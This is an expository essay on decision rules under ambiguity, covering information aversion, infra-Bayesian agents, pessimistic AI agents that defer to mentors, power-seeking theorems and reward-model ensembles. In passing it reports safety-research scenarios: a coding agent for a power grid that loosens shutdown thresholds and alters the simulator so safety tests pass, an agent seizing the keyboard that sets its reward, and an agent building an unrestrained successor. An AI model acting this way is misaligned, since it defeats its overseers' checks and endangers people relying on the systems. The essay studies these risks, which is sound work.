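Suppose a bet costs 0.4 and pays 1 if a fair coin landed heads, for an average gain of 0.1. Before deciding whether to bet, the agent can find out whether the coin "matches" an unrelated event of unknown probability p. They match if the coin landed heads and the event happened, or if it landed tails and the event did not.

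By Bayes' rule, the chance of heads is p after a match and 1 − p after a mismatch. If p could be anything from 0 to 1, the worst-case chance of winning is 0 after either answer, so a maximin agent declines the bet. An agent that foresees this expects 0 if it hears the answer and 0.1 if it doesn't, so it would pay up to 0.1 not to hear it.

The agent here uses prior-by-prior updating. It applies Bayes' rule separately to every distribution it considers possible, then takes the worst case over the results. The chance of heads starts at exactly one half and spreads to the whole range from 0 to 1, whatever the answer. Statisticians call this dilation. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that it conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a final decision.

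Free evidence can't make a Bayesian agent with a single prior worse off on average, because the agent can always ignore it. Picking the best action for each possible observation is at least as good on average as picking the same action for all of them. *Can free evidence be bad* shows that this guarantee doesn't extend to agents with imprecise beliefs.

The other rules do better in this example. Laplace's rule, which treats all values of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, bets after either answer. Hurwicz's rule declines only if the pessimism weight is above 0.6, as BCQ's weight of 0.75 is. Minimax regret bets, because a wrong bet loses at most 0.4 and a missed one forgoes up to 0.6. If it may randomize, it bets 60 per cent of the time, which is worth 0.06 on average, so it would give up as much as 0.04 to avoid the answer.

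### Al-Najjar and Weinstein's critique

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that such behaviour discredits the theories that permit it. They regard a choice as rational only if the chooser would not be embarrassed by it after seeing it analysed. They dispute the view that the common choices in Ellsberg's urn problem are rational, and do not address minimax regret.

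An earlier draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), describes ways an agent might cope. An agent that doesn't anticipate its own later choices may pay towards a plan that it then abandons, and so pay more than it needed to for what it ends up with. An agent that does anticipate them may refuse free information. Committing to the first plan avoids both problems, but the agent then lets sunk costs affect its decisions.

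Before a ball is drawn from Ellsberg's urn, the agent can buy a side bet that pays 10 if the ball is yellow. It then learns whether the ball is yellow, and if it isn't, bets on red or black, also for a prize of 10. If the side bet costs 3, the maximin plan is to buy it and later bet on black. Together, the bets win if the ball is black or yellow, which guarantees an average of 3.67 after the cost, compared with 3.33 for skipping the side bet and later betting on red. If the side bet costs 4, the better plan is to skip it.

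Now suppose the ball is not yellow. An agent that bought the side bet then chooses black, and one that skipped it chooses red, even though the side bet has already lost and both face the same remaining decision.

An agent can also keep to the plan by adjusting its beliefs. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed dropping the distributions that would overturn the original plan. In the coin example, the plan is to bet whatever the answer, so the agent keeps only values of p that are at least 0.4 after a match and at most 0.6 after a mismatch. But a match has a probability of one half whatever p is, so neither answer is evidence about p. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that beliefs should change only in response to facts.

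Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that anyone who allows for ambiguity can have any two of three desirable properties in full, but not all three: freedom to hold any attitude to ambiguity, decisions that depend only on what can still happen, and dynamic consistency. On this view, Al-Najjar and Weinstein's embarrassment reflects their own preference for consistency.

Siniscalchi also denies that the agent dislikes information as such. Hearing the answer can lead it to change its mind later, so its refusal reflects both the value of information and the value of commitment. If it could commit to bet regardless of what it heard, hearing the answer would do no harm. More generally, an agent that can commit to a plan never loses by receiving free information, because one available plan is to ignore it.

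In a variation on the urn, the agent must choose between "red or yellow" and "black". Without further information, its best guarantee is $33. If it will learn whether the ball is yellow before choosing, and can commit to a plan in advance, it can plan to choose "red or yellow" if the ball is yellow and "black" if it is not. This plan wins on black or yellow, which raises the guarantee to $67. Without commitment, the agent would switch to red on learning that the ball is not yellow, which returns the guarantee to $33. The information is then worth nothing to the agent, but the agent has no reason to refuse it.

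Mukerji's *Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling* adds that many of the critique's arguments don't apply to newer models of ambiguity. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein credit the theorists they criticize with exposing a gap in Bayesian methods, which don't explain what makes a belief reasonable.

Siniscalchi's answer convincingly explains the refusal, but the refusal still does harm. A medical program that avoids a free test loses the test's value, whether the cause is an aversion to information or a prediction that the program will later depart from its current plan.

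### Plans that survive the data

Lim and Park show that minimax regret can also lead to plans few people would want to carry out. They consider a trial that assigns each patient to one of two treatments by a fair coin toss. For each treatment, the minimax-regret rule multiplies the number of patients by the success rate minus one half, then picks the treatment with the higher product. Suppose the first treatment succeeded in 550 of 1,000 patients and the second in 99 of 100. The products are 50 and 49, so the rule picks the first treatment, even though it worked 55 per cent of the time and the second worked 99 per cent of the time.

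Under every least favourable prior that supports this choice, the success rates differ by about 0.023, but the difference estimated from the data is 0.44, with a standard error of 0.02. Part of the explanation is that fair coin tosses would practically never split 1,100 patients so unevenly, so the rule's behaviour in this case hardly affects its overall guarantee.

Milder cases occur in real data. In an experiment in Saudi Arabia, researchers told some men how many other men support women working outside the home. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 informed men signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 1 of the 16 uninformed men. Someone following the minimax-regret rule would still withhold the information.

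The repair that Lim and Park propose gives each possible dataset z a probability and scores a plan by

average over z of [ worst expected payoff over the beliefs Q(z) ],

where Q(z) is the set of beliefs the chooser would use after seeing z, such as those that fit a confidence interval. A second version uses the largest regret instead. Each dataset has its own term in the average, so the best plan at the start is also best once the data arrive. In the Saudi experiment, the regret version provides the information whenever the estimated effect is positive. The chooser needs probabilities for the datasets but not for the states of nature, and if every plan is available, those probabilities don't affect what it does after seeing the data.

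However, the repair doesn't remove the aversion to information. In the coin example, suppose Q contains every value of p after either answer. The repaired maximin agent plans to decline the bet in both cases and sticks to that plan, but it gets 0 instead of 0.1, so it would still pay to avoid hearing the answer. Lim and Park's method makes the plan match the later choice, however cautious that choice is.

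### Learning from data of unknown quality

*Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) studies an agent that wants to know which of two hypotheses is true but doesn't know how reliable its data are. Each observation points to the true hypothesis with a probability between 1/2 (useless) and 1 (perfect). A maximin agent plans for the worst case, in which the data are useless, so it ignores them no matter how many it has.

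Minimax regret compares the agent's belief with that of someone who knows the data's quality. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally likely and the agent makes one observation. Someone who knew the observation was useless would give the hypothesis it supports a probability of 0.5, and someone who knew it was perfect would give it 1. If regret is the squared error, the agent chooses 0.75, which is equally far from both.

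As the number of observations n grows, the worst case mixes useless data with slightly informative data, whose informativeness shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The largest expected regret therefore never falls to zero. But if the data's true quality is fixed and better than useless, the agent eventually learns the truth. Its error shrinks roughly like e^(−C√n), while the error of an agent that knows the quality shrinks exponentially in n. To match what that agent learns from n observations, the first agent needs a number of observations that grows with n².

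The agent can learn because it chooses in advance one way of interpreting all possible data. If it instead minimized its largest regret after seeing the data, the worst-case quality could differ for each dataset. Che and colleagues show that more data would then not reduce the largest regret. This complicates Lim and Park's argument for judging a rule after the data arrive. Their approach allows learning only if the set Q(z) narrows as data accumulate, as a confidence interval does.

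### Infra-Bayesian agents

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out in 2020, keeps maximin and changes how the agent updates. Each member of its uncertainty set consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b. It values a return f at

λ × E_μ[f] + b,

and the agent scores a policy by the lowest such value in the set. When an observation rules out some possible futures, the agent removes them from μ but adds to b the return its policy would have earned in them. It then rescales the whole set.

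In the coin example, we can count the 0.4 stake as money in hand, so that betting yields 1 or 0 and declining yields 0.4. The agent plans to bet after either answer, and it hears "match". The mismatch that didn't happen contributes an offset of ½(1 − p). Before rescaling, the two choices have these values:

- Bet: ½p + ½(1 − p) = 0.5 for every p
- Decline: ½ × 0.4 + ½(1 − p), which is only 0.2 when p is 1

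The agent therefore bets, as it planned, and has no reason to avoid the answer. A low p is bad for the bet after a match but would have been good for it after a mismatch, and the offset preserves that compensation. In Siniscalchi's terms, the agent has given up deciding only by what can still happen. Al-Najjar and Weinstein could therefore object that an outcome it knows to be impossible still affects its choice.

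Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. When its set had a single member, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent in four bandit problems.

In another test, one arm's chance of a reward was between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other's was between 0.4 and 0.8, and both could change at every step. The agent always chose the second arm, because its chance of a reward was never below 0.4. It would keep doing so even if the first arm gave more rewards for a long time, which is reasonable only if past rewards don't help predict the next one. The test does little to show which decision rule is best, because all four classic rules choose the second arm.

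A third test was Newcomb's problem, in which the agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that holds 1. The closed box holds 10 if a predictor expects the agent's policy to be taking only that box, and nothing otherwise. Taking only the closed box is the better policy if the predictor is more than 55 per cent accurate, and the agent did so. But it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so its success came from evaluating whole policies, not from caution.

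The most informative test had two arms that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In "risky" worlds, the arm with the higher probability of reward could also give a loss of 1,000. Unlike the Bayesian agents, which started with a probability of being in a risky world, the infra-Bayesian agent did not assign one. The table covers agents that always took the action with the highest estimated value.

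| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well in the risky worlds as a Bayesian with the right prior, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In the mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian's, because it kept avoiding the better arm.

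These results show the benefits and drawbacks of worst-case caution more than the benefits of the new updating rule. Aryal and colleagues have so far covered only problems in which the state does not change, such as bandits, and leave planning over several steps to future work. They have not yet tested whether the rule prevents an agent from abandoning its plans or refusing information.

### Policies trained once and then fixed

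A program that follows one policy, chosen from all those available and never recalculated, is safe from both of Gustafsson's money pumps as long as its designers included the offers in the problem. Regular updates can reintroduce the cycle. If a team replaces the current version whenever a new one has a lower maximum regret in a direct comparison, it could move from a to c, from c to b and from b back to a, paying for retraining each time. Measuring every version's regret against the same list of alternatives prevents this.

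Whether fixing a policy removes the aversion to information depends on how the designers computed it. In the coin example, maximin over whole policies can accept the free answer and bet regardless, which guarantees 0.1. But an algorithm that works backward through a rectangular set lets p be 0 after a match and 1 after a mismatch, so declining the bet comes out best in both cases. If the program can pay to skip the answer, the finished policy will then pay up to 0.1 to do so. Pessimistic value iteration can make the same mistake if the data show little about what follows each answer.

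The sunk-cost objection applies directly to a fixed policy that maximin selected as a whole. In the side-bet example, the program has to remember whether it bought the side bet, even though this no longer affects what it can win. An inspector who recalculated the worst case halfway through would find the program betting on black, where its worst-case chance of winning is 0. To understand why, the inspector would need the original plan and the full set of models behind it.

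## Whether breaking the axioms makes a system safer

An agent that accepts a loss to avoid information does worse by its own standard, but that doesn't show whether it harms anyone else. The axioms of expected utility only require an agent's choices to be consistent with each other, whatever its goal. A program that a trader can drain of money may be no danger to bystanders, and one that satisfies every axiom can do great damage if its designers gave it the wrong reward.

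Breaking an axiom makes a system safer only if it makes the system refrain from acting where its designers are most likely to have made a mistake. Maximin is the natural candidate for a rule that does this, since a single model that predicts a bad outcome can stop the system from acting, however improbable that model is.

### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter make the best case for such a violation in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their idealized agent has a long list of world-models, gives each a prior probability and updates by Bayes' rule. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent can also call on a mentor, who may be a person or a trusted program. At each step it does the following:

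1. It ranks the models by their current probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds β.
2. It finds the policy whose lowest expected return over those models is highest. This return is the pessimistic value.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and works out what that mentor would earn in that world.
4. It lets the mentor act if this figure beats the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is 0.

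Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A new plan returns 0.9, 0.8 and 0 under them, and the usual plan returns 0.6 under all three. With β at 0.8, the agent keeps the first two models and prefers the new plan. With β at 0.95, it keeps all three and prefers the usual plan, although the new plan has the higher average return, 0.78.

Now take an event E that has never happened, such as some kind of accident that nobody has thought of. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent ever being the first to cause E is at most

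(1 − β) / p,

where p is the prior probability of one particular "doom" model. This model matches the true world exactly until E happens, and from then on the reward is 0 forever. Until E happens, the doom model and the true model make the same predictions, so no evidence can count against one without counting equally against the other. The true model's probability seldom falls far below its starting value, so the doom model's seldom does either. If β is high enough, the doom model therefore stays among those the agent considers. Any action that would cause E then has a pessimistic value of 0, and the agent either finds something better or calls the mentor.

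The designers have to include the true world and a doom model for E in the list of models, but they don't have to describe E or even be able to recognize it. Including the doom model requires that a program can detect E within the computing limits that define the list. The proof also assumes that the rewards the agent actually receives never fall to 0, and it doesn't rule out a catastrophe that the mentor causes.

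The required β can be very close to 1. If p is one in a million, a 99 per cent guarantee requires a β of 0.99999999, and a "95% pessimistic" agent has no guarantee. Cohen and Hutter reply that a long period of learning under the mentor would raise the true model's probability before the agent takes over, and the doom model's probability would rise too.

Despite its caution, the agent does at least as well as the mentor in the long run, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. But the proof doesn't establish how long this takes, and the calculation is feasible only for very simple lists of models.

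One of their examples exposes a gap in the guarantee. The mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns 1 while tails earns 0.5. Whatever β is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. Let E be the moment when an observer becomes 99 per cent sure that the choices don't come from a fair coin. The mentor alone would probably never cause E, but with the agent involved, E is certain to happen. If β is close to 1, the choice that triggers E must usually be the mentor's. So a mentor who is safe alone may not be safe when taking over from the agent.

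Cohen and Hutter also argue, informally, that pessimism discourages an agent from seizing control of its own reward. Suppose that in one plausible model, reward is the number someone types at a keyboard, and in another, it is how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent has a reason to take over the keyboard, if only to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent expects almost no reward from doing so, because the operators would not be satisfied.

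### Similar caution from an expected-value maximizer

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) shows that an agent can get a similar guarantee without maximin. The agent maximizes expected return under a prior that covers every computable world and favours simple ones. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the designers let the agent's models include a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value, on the same scale as the rewards, falls to −1 or below. Mentors also take over at random, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them.

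If the agent gives probability h to an endless run of −L, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)h. With L at 999, a probability of 0.2 per cent is enough to trigger the mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own policy is never the first to cause E if L is at least

2^(K + C),

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes E and C is a constant. Each extra bit doubles the required L, so an event that takes 100 bits to describe needs an L above 10³⁰. Their upper limit on how often the agent calls the mentor for safety grows in proportion to L, so for complicated events it says little about any realistic lifetime.

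This agent ranks plans by expected return, so it satisfies the sure-thing principle, which maximin breaks. Its caution comes from a threat that the designers know to be false. A separate rule hands control to the mentor, and the agent plans as if this would never happen.

Both agents treat good and bad novelty alike. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that their agent can't achieve outcomes that require more skill than any mentor has. The agent might also build a successor without the same restraints, and a mentor might be unable to stop the successor.

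Maximin has an advantage when a learned model of a person's behaviour serves as the base distribution for a KL penalty. Suppose the learner gives 99 per cent probability to a model in which the person never takes action X, and 1 per cent to a model in which they take it one time in ten. Averaging gives X a probability of 0.1 per cent. The penalty for always taking X is then only 6.9 times the penalty coefficient, which a high enough proxy reward can outweigh. A pessimistic imitator instead uses the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model gives, which here is 0, so the penalty is infinite. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proves that using a sufficiently pessimistic imitator as the base restrains the system at least as strongly as using the person's true behaviour would. However, the imitator may give every action a probability of 0, so it needs someone it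 can ask for help.

Plaut (2025) objects in *Learning When Not to Learn* that help of this kind can be expensive or impractical at scale, and studies agents that have no mentor but may decline to act. An algorithm that always acts in the first round, whatever it sees, can have infinite expected regret. Plaut's alternative learns only where it can guarantee that a mistake won't be catastrophic. This works if declining to act is harmless.

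### Why many different rules favour power

A theorem in Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* suggests that the choice of rule matters less than one might hope. By power they mean the ability to do well under a wide range of goals. In their main example, Pac-Man can go left and die immediately, or go right and get either a cherry or an apple.

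The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six orders. A maximizer dies in the two orders where death has the highest value and survives in the other four. An agent that minimizes value also survives in four. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 always survives in two orders and has an even chance in the other four. A quantilizer with a uniform base distribution behaves like the maximizer if q is one third and like the satisficer if q is two thirds. Under each of these rules, the orders that make death more likely than survival do not outnumber those that make survival more likely.

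The theorem requires a condition called retargetability. Each goal that leads an agent to favour outcomes in group A must have n shuffled versions that lead it to favour group B, and all the shuffled versions must be distinct, even when they come from different original goals. Then at least n times as many goals favour B as favour A. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2 because death can swap values with either fruit.

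All four classic rules meet this condition here. When each outcome has a row of payoffs over several states instead of a single value, swapping two rows swaps the choice, because all four rules satisfy Milnor's symmetry axiom. If a rule ranks one row above the others, Pac-Man dies in two of the six orders of the rows, under both maximin and Laplace's rule. Breaking invariance to state bonuses or independence of added options does not change that number.

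However, the theorem counts possible goals, and designers don't choose goals by shuffling. The count also depends on how one lists the outcomes. If death at each of 100 places in the maze were a separate outcome, most orders would favour death. (Laplace's rule has the same weakness with split states.)

The result for quantilizers covers only uniform base distributions. Suppose the base distribution assigns a probability of 90 per cent to death and 5 per cent to each fruit. With q at one half, the quantilizer picks each fruit at most 10 per cent of the time, so it picks death most often under all six orderings of the outcomes. A base distribution that gives power-seeking actions a low probability can therefore remove the tendency to seek power.

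Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids it in a different way. If β is high enough, causing an unprecedented event almost certainly has no value to the agent, whatever its goals, and this includes gaining power in an unprecedented way. The shuffling argument fails because the doom models always attach the penalty to unprecedented events, so it can't be shuffled onto familiar ones.

An algorithm's capability can also affect how retargetable it is. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the older algorithm DQN never learns to leave the first room, so no choice of reward can make it leave. Algorithms that explore better can reach many more outcomes outside that room than inside it. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable algorithms to be more retargetable in general, and thus more inclined to seek power, but they don't claim to have proved that anyone will build a dangerous system.

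### A choice with a possible catastrophe

The rules do give different answers when one option might end in disaster.

| Option | Good state | Bad state | Worst | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 100 | −50 | −50 | **25** | **50** |
| Safe | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 100 |

Minimax regret, Laplace's rule and Hurwicz's rule with equal weights all choose the risky option, and only maximin chooses the safe one. Hurwicz's rule also chooses the safe option when the pessimism weight is above two thirds, as it is in BCQ. If randomizing is possible, minimax regret chooses the risky option with probability two thirds.

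The payoffs are odd for a catastrophe because they imply that one success makes up for two disasters, so this argument for maximin is weaker than it looks. The next table varies the payoff in the bad state and shows what each rule chooses.

| Risky option in the bad state | Maximin | Minimax regret | Laplace | Hurwicz, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | Safe | Risky | Risky | Risky |
| −500 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
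| Designers left this state out | Risky | Risky | Risky | Risky |

The choice of rule matters only in the first row. Once the loss is larger than the possible gain, all four rules choose the safe option. Maximin still has the one advantage of ignoring exaggerated benefits. If a faulty proxy raises the gain from 100 to 1,000, the other three rules take the risk even when the loss is 500.

No rule helps in the last row, because leaving a state out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes how this could happen with a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. The agent's reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so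 that the tests still pass. Suppose the designers use ten reward functions instead of one, but all ten count protective shutdowns as outages. Loosening the thresholds then scores best under every one, so maximin recommends it too.

### When doing nothing causes the harm

Maximin can also fail when the table is complete and correct. Suppose a patient has one of two diseases, and only the first responds to treatment.

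| Option | First disease | Second disease | Worst | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 100 | −50 | −50 | **50** |
| Wait | −40 | 0 | **−40** | 140 |

Maximin selects waiting, while the other three rules select treatment. Waiting is 140 worse than treatment if the patient has the first disease and 50 better if they have the second. If the loss from waiting were 60 instead of 40, maximin would also select treatment, so it isn't inherently biased toward inaction. But designers tend to assume that doing nothing is safe and score it 0, which leaves out the harm from waiting.

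Agents that defer or abstain have the same problem. A car in an unfamiliar situation on a motorway can't simply stop, and a mentor may not respond in time. In a new epidemic, the mentor may have no more information than the program. Cohen and Hutter themselves cite Gaskett's 2003 experiments, in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

### Limiting how hard a system optimizes

Marklund and colleagues ask how much designers must communicate about what they want before a highly capable agent is safe. They compare two baselines. The contemporary value is the best that a policy can achieve with no information about the world or the designers' wishes. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies there. The primordial value is what a capable agent achieves for the designers when it pursues a goal unrelated to their wishes, and it is likely to be much worse. Marklund and colleagues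 call a result catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between these two values.

They prove that a reward function that keeps a perfect optimizer above this threshold must carry at least

D / p

bits of information about what the designers want. Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible worlds, that a capable agent could bring about any one given outcome. D is the KL divergence between two weighted coins. One lands heads with a probability equal to the threshold, and the other with a probability equal to the primordial value plus half its standard deviation.

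With a threshold of 0.5 and a second figure of 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the reward function needs at least four billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot for a person to write but not for a dataset. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive total by supposing that specifying a single safe outcome might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan would need millions or billions of such outcomes. How alarming the theorem is therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which nobody has measured.

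The proof also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second version of the proof assumes that designers can generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. As a remedy, Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers correct the reward while the system is running, but neither version covers this.

Their third theorem concerns weaker optimization, where the agent incurs a KL penalty for moving away from an even mixture of the best uninformed policies. Some combination of reward function and penalty strength beats the contemporary value, however few bits the designers can send. The only condition is that some policies in the mixture may turn out better than others.

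This supports the idea behind quantilizers, whose cost bound also depends on staying close to a harmless distribution. But the theorem only proves that a suitable reward function and penalty exist. It doesn't provide a way to find them or show how large the gain would be, and a penalty that is too weak would still allow a catastrophe. Since the KL penalty is also a form of maximin, the same system can be described as violating the axioms or as maximizing a penalized reward.

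### Changing the rule and changing the set

Few experiments vary both the decision rule and the set of possibilities. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) comes closest. It tests groups of five reward models for training language models, combining their scores by the average (Laplace's rule), the minimum (maximin), the median, or the average minus the standard deviation. In some groups, the five models share their initial training on general text and differ only in the random choices made during later training on human preferences. In others, the initial training differs too, which makes the models more diverse.

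In one test, a language model wrote many summaries of each online post, and a group of reward models picked the best one. A larger reward model then compared that summary with an ordinary one.

| Reward models, using the average score | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| One model | 85.3% |
| Five models with shared initial training | 87.3% |
| Five models with different initial training | **90.0%** |

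The ways of combining scores generally performed similarly. The average was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum did worse overall. With smaller reward models on this task, however, the cautious formulas did slightly better than the average.

Because of the axiom the minimum breaks, Eisenstein and colleagues also had to add a training term that pulls each model's scores toward zero. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only which of two responses is better, so adding a constant to all its scores for a prompt doesn't change how it ranks the responses. If one model scores everything 5 points higher than another, the minimum never uses the higher model's scores, but the difference doesn't affect a ranking by average.

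Neither change stopped the language model from exploiting errors that all five reward models shared. If all five overrate a list by the same amount, the lowest score is as wrong as the average. When the researchers trained the language model to be helpful, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8 per cent in the human data to roughly 50 per cent. Summaries doubled in length. When they trained it for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

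These experiments used small models and measured average quality, where a rule designed for the worst case helps least. They didn't measure how often maximin would have prevented a rare disaster that only one of the five models could detect.
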